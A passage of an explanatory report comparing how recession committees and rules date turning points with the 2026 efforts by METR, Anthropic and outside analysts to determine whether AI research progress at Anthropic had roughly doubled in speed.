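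The algorithm's best result was in 2008, when its recession probability reached 100% with the August data, just after the government had raised its estimate of second-quarter growth to 3.3%. An official who trusted it would have known about the recession before the worst of the financial crisis. But the same kind of warning in July 2024 was wrong, and an official could not have told the two cases apart from the algorithm's output.

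The simulation also gives the algorithm advantages it would not have had in real time. The vacancy figures for the years before 2001 are reconstructions that economists published in 2010 and 2021, so nobody could have run this algorithm in 1980 or 1990. When Michaillat chose to use unemployment and vacancies, he already knew that they had tracked past recessions well. Chauvet and Piger's test was stricter about data, since it used figures as they stood before revision.

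Michaillat compared 34 ways of selecting rules, and the seven that favoured the earliest warnings in past data performed worst on new episodes. The worst method picked the single earliest rule, and it gave an average recession probability of about 96% across 2023 and 2024. Rules that look fastest in hindsight often just fit the accidents of past recessions. Selecting rules that reached certainty quickly worked best.

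### Readings in 2026

None of these rules signaled a recession in 2026, even though the output and employment figures conflicted for part of the year. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026) put the Sahm indicator at 0.00, and the November unemployment rate, published the next day, gave no reason to expect the indicator to rise. Michaillat's current algorithm gave a recession probability of 0% for every month from January to August.

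The second reading is less independent than it appears. After the false alarm of 2023–2024, Michaillat added those years to the data as a period without a recession and reran the algorithm. Of the 1,521 rules that had fitted every episode up to 2021, only 1,028 still fitted. The rejected rules included the one the algorithm had used since 1995, which still gave a 12% probability of recession at the end of 2025.

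The replacement has a lower threshold of 0.47 points, exactly the level its indicator reached during the slowdown. It gives a recession probability of 0% for every month since December 2020, including May 2025, which the first version of the paper put at 71%. The new rule has less room for error because the gap between its two thresholds is 2.4% of the indicator's range, down from 7.4%. A slightly larger slowdown without a recession would make it fail too.

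### Rules that depend on the committee

Michaillat could correct the algorithm only because he treated the fact that the committee had not declared a recession as proof that there hadn't been one. The other threshold rules also depend on the committee's decisions. Sahm's threshold of 0.5 points and Michaillat and Saez's 0.3 are each about the lowest value that avoids false alarms, meaning signals that the committee's chronology does not confirm.

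A rule fitted to the committee's past dates predicts what the committee will eventually say. This is useful because people accept the committee's dates, but the rule can't show whether those dates are right. The Romers doubt the starting quarter of four recessions since 1978, and the rule will tend to reproduce any mistakes in the official dates. It also has to change when the committee's practice does. In 2020 the committee declared a recession that lasted only two months, and a fifth of the rules that had been perfect until then failed to fit it.

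With only 15 recessions to test against and millions of possible rules, it is easy to find a rule with a perfect record. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) reports 137,457 rules that made no errors from 1947 to 2021. With so many to choose from, a perfect record is little help in predicting which rules will work next time.

Economists estimate Hamilton's model without the committee's dates. But someone still has to decide how high the probability of a recession must be before calling one, and researchers usually judge such models by how well they match the committee's dates. There is no accepted list of past accelerations in AI progress, so researchers would have no agreed dates for fitting a threshold rule or for checking the regimes estimated by a model like Hamilton's.

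A rule produces a result within days of the data's release, and no committee member can delay it or be suspected of biasing it. Rules are therefore much better suited than a committee to triggering automatic payments, since a legislature can write the formula into law and accept the occasional mistake. The committee is better at deciding afterwards whether the signal was right, because its members can ask why unemployment rose or whether vacancies had been abnormally high, which the threshold rules did not take into account in 2024.

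Michaillat suggests that the committee might benefit from considering unemployment and vacancies. This could speed up its announcements and would fit the Romers' proposal to define recessions by rising slack. But if the committee began to rely on the same two series as the rules, agreement between the committee and the rules would no longer be much of a check on either.

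## Recession committees in other countries

The NBER dated recessions for almost 50 years before it formed its committee, so the committee's success may owe more to that history than to its design. Committees founded later elsewhere are a better test of the design. *Econometric methods for business cycle dating* (Camacho and Gadea, 2022) lists committees in the euro area, Spain, Brazil, Canada, France and Mexico. In Japan, the government dates recessions itself.

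### The euro area's version of the committee

The Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists, founded the Euro Area Business Cycle Dating Committee in 2003. Since 2019 it has run the committee jointly with the Euro Area Business Cycle Network (EABCN), which links academics with researchers at central banks.

The committee consists of five CEPR researchers. According to EABCN's *How does the Committee Define a Business Cycle?*, CEPR's president and EABCN's scientific chair appoint the committee's chair. These three and EABCN's scientific vice-chair then appoint the other members. Central banks are linked to the committee through EABCN, although EABCN has no say over the dates. EABCN's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 25 institutional members, nearly all central banks, whose representatives approve EABCN's budget.

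The EABCN committee took its definition of a recession largely from the NBER, but adds that the decline is "usually visible in two or more consecutive quarters of negative growth". It dates recessions by quarter rather than by month because European quarterly data are more reliable. Besides GDP, it looks at employment, consumption and investment. It dated a recession from 1980 to 1982 even though GDP was higher at the end than at the beginning, because investment and employment had fallen sharply.

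Until October 2012 the committee also required a turning point to appear in most member countries. It now uses only totals for the whole area, so it can declare a recession while some members are still growing. Relying on totals also makes its decisions vulnerable to unusual figures from a single member. In 2025 it warned that Ireland's volatile national accounts, which often have little to do with activity inside Ireland, can distort the totals.

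The table shows the turning points the committee has announced since its founding, with dates from EABCN. Each lag runs from the middle month of the quarter.

| Turning point | Announced | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, first quarter of 2008 | 31 March 2009 | 13 |
| Trough, second quarter of 2009 | 4 October 2010 | 17 |
| Peak, third quarter of 2011 | 15 November 2012 | 15 |
| Trough, first quarter of 2013 | 1 October 2015 | 32 |
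| Peak, fourth quarter of 2019 | 29 September 2020 | 10 |
| Trough, second quarter of 2020 | 9 November 2021 | 18 |

CEPR's euro area committee takes an average of 12.7 months to announce peaks and 22.3 months to announce troughs. Both lags are longer than the NBER's, partly because the committee waits for quarterly data. In April 2020, VoxEU, CEPR's policy website, reported the committee's view that activity would almost surely be much lower in the first half of the year than at the end of 2019. But the committee does not forecast, and it announced the peak almost four months after the NBER announced the American one.

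### Deciding when the 2011 recession ended

The committee's hardest decision was when to declare the end of the recession that began after the third quarter of 2011. The previous expansion had raised output by 4%, but output was still about 2% below its early 2008 level when that expansion ended.

When the committee announced the 2011 peak, it also published an estimate of how likely it was to be wrong, which the NBER has never done. It used the size of past data revisions to calculate a 75% probability that, three years later, it would still place a GDP peak in that quarter. According to Bruegel's *Blogs review*, it saw about a 5% chance that revised GDP for the second quarter of 2012 would turn out higher than at the peak. It was therefore much more confident that output had fallen than about when the fall had begun.

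Euro area GDP grew slightly in the second quarter of 2013, and the committee met on 9 October to consider whether the recession was over. It concluded that the recovery was too short and too weak to rule out a pause in the recession. The committee's chair, Weil, explained in *Is the euro area out of recession?* that this judgement did not depend on having two quarters of growth and was not a forecast for 2014.

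At its next meeting, on 11 June 2014, the committee again declined to name a trough. GDP had been rising for a year, and by the two-quarter rule the recession had ended in early 2013, but the total gain was less than 1% and the labour market had hardly changed. According to EABCN's summary, the committee thought that the euro area might be in "a prolonged pause in the recession", and would probably have named the first quarter of 2013 as the trough if the recovery had been stronger.

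The committee was worried about a relapse. According to VoxEU, members would have treated another fall in output as the same recession resuming, not as a third one since 2008. The committee's later estimate that output fell 1.5% supports that concern, since a gain of less than 1% would have left GDP at least half a percent below its 2011 peak.

The column's other argument, that the supposed expansion did not "look and feel like an expansion", was weaker because the committee's own definition, like the NBER's, allows for very slow growth in an expansion. The column added that calls for government intervention are stronger during recessions. It did not give this as a reason for the decision, but a committee that discusses the political effects of its label invites suspicion that those effects influenced its decision.

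In October 2015 the committee placed the trough in the first quarter of 2013, the same quarter it had mentioned in June 2014. Waiting the extra 16 months reduced the risk that a relapse would follow the announcement, but didn't change the date. Readers also lost less from the delay than the 32-month lag suggests, because anyone who had read the June 2014 statement already knew the most likely date.

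The committee published that statement under a practice it adopted in October 2013. Before then, it published its findings only when it had dated a turning point. It now publishes them after every meeting, because it considers a decision not to date a turning point just as informative. Since 2019 it has also had a mandate to comment on the economy every spring and autumn.

This practice proved useful in 2023 and 2024. In June 2023, after two slightly negative quarters, the euro area committee explained that small declines are common when trend growth is close to zero and that employment was still growing. EABCN's *Latest News* (2024) shows that the committee rejected the recession label again in March 2024, after GDP growth had been "a whisper below zero" for two quarters. During a similar dispute in the United States in 2022, the NBER committee made no announcement, and the White House explained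 the NBER's definition instead.

### France's combination of models and judgement

The French Economic Association (AFSE) created its dating committee in October 2020. The nine founding members describe their methods in *Dating business cycles in France* (Aviat, Bec and colleagues, 2021). They included university professors and economists from research institutes, the French Treasury and the OECD, whereas NBER committee members do not work in government when they vote.

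The committee first uses algorithms and regime-switching models to find candidate recessions. Its members then compare the candidates with the economic history of the period and make the final choice. They argue that judgement is necessary because the models' results depend on how economists specify them and which years they cover. The committee dates recessions by quarter and, like the NBER, considers the depth, diffusion and duration of a decline.

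The committee identified four recessions between 1970 and the pandemic: 1974–1975, 1980, 1992–1993 and 2008–2009. It dated the pre-pandemic peak to the fourth quarter of 2019. The paper appeared in July 2021, 20 months after that peak, but the committee did not exist for the first 11 of those months, so the delay is weak evidence of how quickly it normally works.

Unlike the NBER, the committee treats the dates of the current and previous cycles as provisional. Its members expect the public to notice a final date only if it differs from the provisional one. Provisional dates could let the committee announce troughs sooner, because it could correct a mistake without breaking its own rules. It has made too few decisions so far for anyone to know whether it will.

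### Japan's official dates

Japan's recession dates come from the Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI), part of the government's Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office convenes a panel of outside economists. According to ESRI's *Business-Cycle Dating* (2022), the institute's president then sets the date in light of their discussion. In 2020, Reuters described the panel as seven private economists led by Hiroshi Yoshikawa of Rissho University.

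The process relies heavily on one statistic, the historical diffusion index. ESRI marks the peaks and troughs of about ten indicators, including industrial output, exports, retail sales and job availability, then calculates what share of the indicators are in a rising phase each month. A peak is likely when this share drops below 50%, and a trough when it climbs back above 50%. The panel also checks that the change was large and lasted long enough.

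*Estimating Business Cycle Turning Points with Real-Time Data* (Komaki 2010, in Japanese) recalculated the index from the figures available at each meeting. For cycles since 1983, the resulting dates matched the official ones exactly, except for one provisional peak in 1991. An outsider could therefore have reproduced almost all of these decisions, which is not true of the NBER's.

ESRI releases its conclusions in stages. A monthly assessment, based on fixed rules and moving averages, provisionally signals when the economy has probably entered a recession. The panel later agrees on a provisional date, and then on a confirmed one. In July 2020, the panel provisionally dated the peak before the most recent recession, 21 months after it occurred, and ESRI confirmed the date two years later. Confirmation can change a date, as in 2015, when ESRI moved the 2012 peak from April to March.

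*Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* reports an average delay of 26.5 months in announcing the six peaks since 1991. It gives a delay of 37 months for the October 2018 peak, measured to November 2021, but the panel had already provisionally announced that peak in July 2020. Using the earlier announcement lowers the average to about 24 months.

### Accusations of bias in Japan

In its most disputed decision, the panel did not call the slump after Japan's April 2014 consumption tax increase a recession. The diffusion index stayed below 50% from that month until February 2016, but the panel reasoned that the decline had not spread to enough of the economy, because two of the indicators had not peaked.

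Nagahama (2020), in *The Recession before the Consumption Tax Rise Is Finally Recognised* (in Japanese), found this unconvincing. Nagahama, chief economist at the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, pointed out that the panel had recognised the 2012 recession even though at least three indicators had not peaked. ESRI's combined index of activity also fell more after the tax rise (6.7%) than in 2012 (6.0%). He called for a private research body to take over the dating, as in the United States.

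The decision helped the government of Shinzo Abe, who came to power in December 2012, just as an expansion began. A peak in March 2014 would have ended that expansion after 16 months. But there were economic reasons not to declare a recession, including the steady fall in unemployment that Romer and Romer pointed out. The comparison with 2012 is stronger evidence of inconsistency than of bias.

The panel's next major decision contradicted the government. In January 2019 the government said that the expansion had probably become Japan's longest since the Second World War. Eighteen months later, while Abe was still in office, the panel decided that the expansion had already ended in October 2018, after 71 months, two months short of the record (The Japan Times, 2020).

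Private committees also face complaints about consistency. In Canada, GDP fell for two quarters in 2015, and one member of the C.D. Howe Institute's private dating council argued that the council had called a recession in the same situation in 1980. The institute's *Evidence Mounts that 2015 Downturn was no Recession* explains that most members disagreed because the 2015 decline had not spread as widely as the one in 1980.

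### Official status, speed and public attention

ESRI compiles Japan's GDP figures and has an almost mechanical dating method, but it has been the slowest of the three bodies to announce peaks. The table uses provisional announcements for Japan's troughs and latest peak.

| Body | Average lag for peaks, in months | Average lag for troughs, in months |
|---|---|---|
| NBER | 7.3 | 15.2 |
| Euro area committee | 12.7 | 22.3 |
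| Japan | About 24 | 18 (2012 and 2020 only) |

The averages cover different recessions, and Japan's have often been mild and hard to detect. For the peaks around the start of 2008, the lags were much closer together, at 12 months for the NBER, 13 for the euro area and 17 for Japan. Japan's dates are official and based on a formula, but its announcements still have not been quick, probably because ESRI can mark a peak in each indicator only once later data show that the indicator has turned.

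Official status seems to bring attention. Newspapers routinely cite ESRI's dates, and Reuters and The Japan Times covered the panel's 2020 decision, although the government's lost record made it unusually newsworthy. The euro area committee has a smaller audience. EABCN's website, which also advertises its conferences and training courses, had 32,110 views in the year to September 2025. On the day the committee announced the 2011 peak, DW's *Recession returns to eurozone* (2012) reported that two quarters of falling output were the official definition of a recession. Aviat and colleagues write that the committees in Brazil, Spain and Canada are also little known to the public.

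### How much acceptance depends on history

Specialists accepted the euro area committee within about a decade. In 2012, Econbrowser's *Europe in recession* called it the European counterpart of the NBER and used its date without argument. In *The euro area business cycle and its drivers*, Rodriguez Palenzuela, Grigoraș and colleagues at the European Central Bank use the committee's chronology as the benchmark for their own algorithm. The algorithm's monthly turning points fall within four months of the committee's. The researchers still want automated tools, because the committee does not date recessions in individual countries and there is no common standard for dating them in real time.

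A new committee therefore doesn't need a century of its own history to persuade economists, though the euro area committee inherited some of the NBER's reputation by openly copying a familiar institution and definition. It also started well. Its first finding, in September 2003, was that the weak economy since 2001 was a pause in an expansion, not a recession, and later revisions erased the quarterly declines in GDP.

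It probably also helped that no other body had an established chronology for the euro area as a whole. France's committee had competition from the start, because two American organisations, the Economic Cycle Research Institute and the Conference Board, already published dates for French recessions. Both include a recession in 2002–2003 that the French committee does not recognise. If French economists came to prefer the committee's dates, that would be good evidence for its design, but the committee has not yet dated a recession that began after its founding.

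There is much less evidence on politicians and the public. No single government is responsible for the whole euro area economy, so the euro area committee has not faced a dispute like the American ones of 2004 and 2022. Japan's panel has contradicted its government, but ESRI's dates are official whether or not people trust them. Without polls on trust in any of these bodies, there is no good way to separate the effects of design, history and official backing.

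A panel on AI progress would start in a position more like that of France's committee than the euro area's. Epoch AI and METR already publish estimates of when progress sped up, and the panel would have no long-accepted definition of an acceleration to borrow.

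## Anthropic in 2026: dating an acceleration from a company's internal data

No committee dates accelerations in AI progress. During 2026, METR, Anthropic, and other outside analysts each tried to determine whether progress at Anthropic had sped up. METR concluded in November that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Outsiders cannot fully check that conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

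### Too early to tell in spring 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview followed two months later and was exceptionally good at hacking. That spring, Benjamin Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether an intelligence explosion (very fast AI progress driven by AI systems improving their successors) had begun. He compared several indicators, as the NBER committee does, and concluded that it was too early to tell.

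The benchmark evidence depended on which models Mythos was compared with. Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch AI's ECI, called AECI. On that index, Mythos looked like about six months of progress in two months when compared with Anthropic's earlier models. Outside analysts converted the same scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google, and found it roughly on trend. Anthropic had been behind on that scale, so it may have been catching up.

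METR's time horizon didn't settle the question. Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate, but on or slightly below the trend at 80%. Todd estimated that Mythos would succeed half the time on tasks that take about 40 hours. METR's tests could not confirm this because their longest task took 30 hours.

The jump might also have been temporary. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. A company can bring progress forward with an unusually large training run, but it cannot keep increasing its computing power at that rate. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the same possibility, and added that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily to its internal tests. One release is not enough to distinguish a single jump from a faster trend. Epoch AI compares candidate trends by how well each predicts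 scores that were not used to fit it, and such a test requires several models released after a break.

Revenue was harder to game, but the developers' combined revenue can accelerate without any one of them growing faster. The combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate moves towards tenfold as Anthropic's share of the total rises. Anthropic's own growth did speed up, to an annualised 81-fold in the first quarter, but Todd thought a shortage of computing power would soon slow it down.

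He also looked at the price of computing power, which should rise if AI systems do more valuable work. The price normally falls by about 30% a year but had risen by 30% in four months. However, the popularity of Anthropic's new coding and office tools could have caused the rise even if the pace of research had not changed.

### Surveys of researchers' productivity

Todd's last indicator was uplift, the factor by which AI assistance raises researchers' output. Most of the evidence comes from asking Anthropic's staff. The table also includes a later poll and a count of code.

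| Period in 2026 | Measure | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| February | Staff estimates for Opus 4.6 | 2 (median), 2.5 (mean) |
| Spring | Staff estimates for Mythos Preview | 4 (geometric mean) |
| April to June | Lines of code per engineer per day | 8 |
| October | Informal polls about the best internal model | About 12 |

None of these figures is a reliable measure of uplift. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. The October figure comes from Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. METR gave the polls little weight because respondents had not thought hard about their answers.

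The earlier surveys were more formal but also weak. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing of the questions could influence the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR had previously found that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In one study, software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI sped them up.

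Todd also describes a survey of 18 researchers about whether Mythos could replace an entry-level colleague. One said it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents.

A constant bias would matter less for detecting an acceleration, because it would inflate every survey by the same factor and leave the trend unchanged. But the surveys asked different questions of different respondents and used different kinds of average, so the rise from 2 to 12 is only weak evidence that uplift grew sixfold.

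Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defined uplift more strictly in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. By his definition, uplift is fourfold if Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI assistance or to trade all of it for technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. He considered fourfold uplift very unlikely. According to Todd, he estimated the factor at about 1.6.

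Even a large uplift produces a much smaller speedup in overall progress, because research also needs computing power. Todd reckoned that an uplift of 1.6 would make progress about 1.2 times as fast, and Anthropic estimated that an uplift of four would make it less than twice as fast. Neither speedup was enough to explain Mythos, which would have required progress about three times as fast as before. This was Todd's main reason for doubting that AI-driven research had caused the jump.

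### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

Todd had no agreed standard for how large an acceleration had to be. Anthropic has set one for itself in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version in force since 8 July includes a threshold for automated AI research, which the company can reach in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For the latter, the policy sets three conditions:

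- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and at double the fastest extended rate it has seen without them.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

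An extended rate is one that lasted for at least three model generations. Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as in two years at the earlier pace. In the policy's example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain in "effective" computing power. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be about 81-fold (9 × 9). According to the policy, doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

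The threshold is much more exact than the NBER's definition of a recession, but its standard of proof is looser than the committee's. Anthropic needs only to "expect" the doubling, and the link to automation need only be "plausible." The requirement of three model generations applies only to the old rate, so the company could meet the threshold without first showing that the faster pace had lasted.

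Other developers' 2025 frameworks set different thresholds. OpenAI's most severe category for AI self-improvement included achieving a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's framework referred to progress accelerating substantially from historical rates, without specifying a multiple or a minimum period. A doubling of the rate of progress would be far too small for OpenAI's category and might or might not meet Google DeepMind's threshold.

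If Anthropic decides that it has crossed its threshold, its plans include doing ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development work and using AI systems to search the logs for signs of trouble, and having at least one outside expert review its risk reports. It also recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt them alone.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

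Anthropic said in an August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it believed the speedup was still just short of a doubling. It had become less confident that the speedup was below that level, because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. Benzinga (2026) reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products and internal systems.

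METR also read the private version, which was more hesitant. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that it was plausible "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

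A factor of 1.97 is indistinguishable from 2 when the inputs are this uncertain, so the public wording made the position look safer than the evidence did. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

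The company's language then changed. In the filing for its share offering, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

### METR's assessment

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data and metrics, headcount and the company's use of AI. It did not ask to try the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

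METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025 and published several estimates. News reports and commentators have sometimes mixed up the ranges of these estimates, so the table lists them separately.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Range | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 | 95% confidence interval for errors in each model's score |
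| AECI, other methods | | 1.1 to 2.9 | Different analysis choices, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed |
| AECI, with all developers' models | 1.4 times | | |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 | Figures that would not have surprised METR |

The confidence interval is the least informative of these ranges. As Brinsa explains, it leaves out uncertainty about which models belong in the analysis, and most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. The interval implies that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast, but one reasonable method put it at 1.1, which is barely an acceleration.

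The figure of 1.4 raises the broader problem of using one company's data to make a claim about AI as a whole. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Todd had run into a similar problem in the spring, when Mythos stood out among Anthropic's models but not in the industry. One company is an even narrower basis for such a claim than manufacturing was for dating the 2001 recession.

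Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9, and made it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. An observer with only the public models could still have argued this. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most employees could use it. Outsiders who track public releases would not have had the scores or the dates.

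METR's overall judgement rests partly on evidence besides AECI, most of it secret, and not everyone on its team agreed with the judgement. This judgement applies to well-specified tasks, whose answers a computer or a person can clearly grade. Progress may be slower in open-ended work, such as deciding which experiments to try. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

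### Thirteen months after October 2025

METR's published results include a confidence interval for the size of the change but apparently none for its date, so it is safer to treat October 2025 as a dividing line between the two periods than as an estimate of when the trend broke. If someone chose that date because scores rose after it, the comparison would tend to exaggerate the change, much as rules that economists fit to past recessions work better on those recessions than on new ones.

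Accounts also differ on the earlier period used for comparison. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes it as the previous twelve months, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) compares the present pace with the pace a year ago. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives it as March 2024 to October 2025, as Brinsa and Bot Mutiny do. This longer baseline includes a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

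If October 2025 marks the start, METR's announcement lag was 13 months. That is a month longer than the NBER committee has ever taken to announce a peak, close to the euro area committee's average, and about six months shorter than Epoch AI's lag for the break in the ECI.

METR published twelve weeks after it began work and a week after it finished. Most of the lag came before August, while no outside evaluator was examining the company's records in such depth. But the NBER committee's lag comes mostly after the first figures are public. A panel on AI could therefore announce a change much sooner if companies gave it regular access, though it would still need several models to establish a trend.

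At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would have made about 25 months of ordinary progress in those 13 months. A given delay therefore covers more AI progress once the acceleration has begun, whereas a recession does not run its course any faster because the committee is late.

### How much of the change AI caused

The NBER committee can date a recession without agreeing on its cause, but Anthropic's threshold requires at least a plausible cause. METR therefore had to ask what had sped up progress.

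METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power Anthropic used for training did not explain the acceleration. The evidence that AI itself was the cause was less decisive. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the largest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, and METR found that AI systems had not yet done major, high-impact training work independently.

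The 80% is a share of the increase in speed, not of the total speed. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would have raised it from 1.2 to 2 times the earlier speed, a factor of about 1.7. The policy allows this because it requires only that automation account for a substantial part of the doubling.

The start date also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, so an acceleration driven mainly by AI may have begun some months after October, even if overall progress sped up in October. If so, METR's lag for the change that matters most to Anthropic's policy was shorter than 13 months, but nobody has published a start date for that change.

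### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. On her reading, METR found both the doubling and a plausible link to AI. The policy's wording supports her view. It sets a low standard for showing that AI is the cause, and the word "expect" means the company does not have to wait until it has measured a full doubling.

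The strongest objection is that METR's baseline may be too slow. The policy requires double the fastest extended rate of progress that Anthropic had seen without significant help from AI, but METR's main comparison uses a 19-month average that includes the slow stretch. If the fastest run of three model generations had been 20% faster than that average, an acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6. Cotra may still be right, since METR also relied on evidence it could not publish, but the published figures alone do not show whether this part of the threshold has been met.

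Cotra also works out what a doubling would imply for uplift. AI capabilities depend on computing power and on what Anthropic has called compute multipliers, the better algorithms and designs that get more out of each chip. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers have to supply all the extra progress. Let *s* be their share of progress at the old rate, and *f* the factor by which they speed up. Overall progress then speeds up by:

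*a* = 1 + *s*(*f* − 1)

For *a* to equal 2, *f* must be 3 if *s* is one half and 2.5 if *s* is two thirds. This is the range Cotra considers reasonable. Finding new multipliers takes researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model that weights the two equally, so *f* is the square root of the uplift. This gives the following results.

| Uplift to researchers | Speed-up in compute multipliers | Overall, if *s* is one half | Overall, if *s* is two thirds |
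|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The rows for 1.6 and 4 agree with the spring estimates from Todd and Anthropic. They also show how much must have changed if METR is right. Cotra estimates that doubling progress requires an uplift of roughly 4 to 9, after allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

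She then raises it to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. The human workforce grows at about the old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold progress at its new pace. She notes that 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in October.

That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because emoji polls are poor evidence and her result depends heavily on the size of the acceleration. If the acceleration were 1.4, as estimated with all developers' models, the same formula would require an uplift of only about 3, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. METR's range therefore covers both a moderately useful assistant and something close to the time warp Cotra describes, in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside.

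According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. This makes it less likely that METR's evaluators found a doubling because they were looking for one. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times, the top of Greenblatt's range, so the assessment makes his forecast look too low but doesn't quite rule it out.

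### Naam's case against a runaway loop

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, before METR published. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. But he doubts that the process can sustain itself without more outside resources. He estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for that, and stronger still for runaway improvement.

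As a simplified example, suppose that every 10 points of improvement in AI lead to another 1 or 2, because better AI helps with research. Those extra points lead to further gains in the same proportion, but the total comes to only about 11 to 12.5 points. Progress then stops unless people add more money, chips or staff. For the loop to sustain itself, each 10 points would have to produce another 10.

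Naam gives several reasons to expect weak feedback. Real research is harder than the benchmarks on which AI does best, so high scores bring sharply diminishing returns in practice. Ideas also become harder to find. Developers have needed exponentially more resources just to maintain the pace of progress, and they may need better AI just to maintain it too. A large rise in researchers' productivity could then leave the rate of progress almost unchanged.

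He also argued that the data showed no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's evidence from unreleased models weakens this point, because it suggests a lasting increase in speed that was hard to see in public releases. It weakens the rest of his case less, because a doubling in the rate of progress, though a large acceleration, does not show that another doubling will follow or that progress would continue if investment stopped growing.

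Cotra's calculation assumes, as Naam does, that ideas get harder to find and that uplift has to keep growing to hold progress at its new rate. They disagree about whether AI is improving fast enough to overcome this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Ben Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the evidence most directly relevant to Naam's argument. Naam calls for better data and accepts that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

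### What Anthropic kept secret

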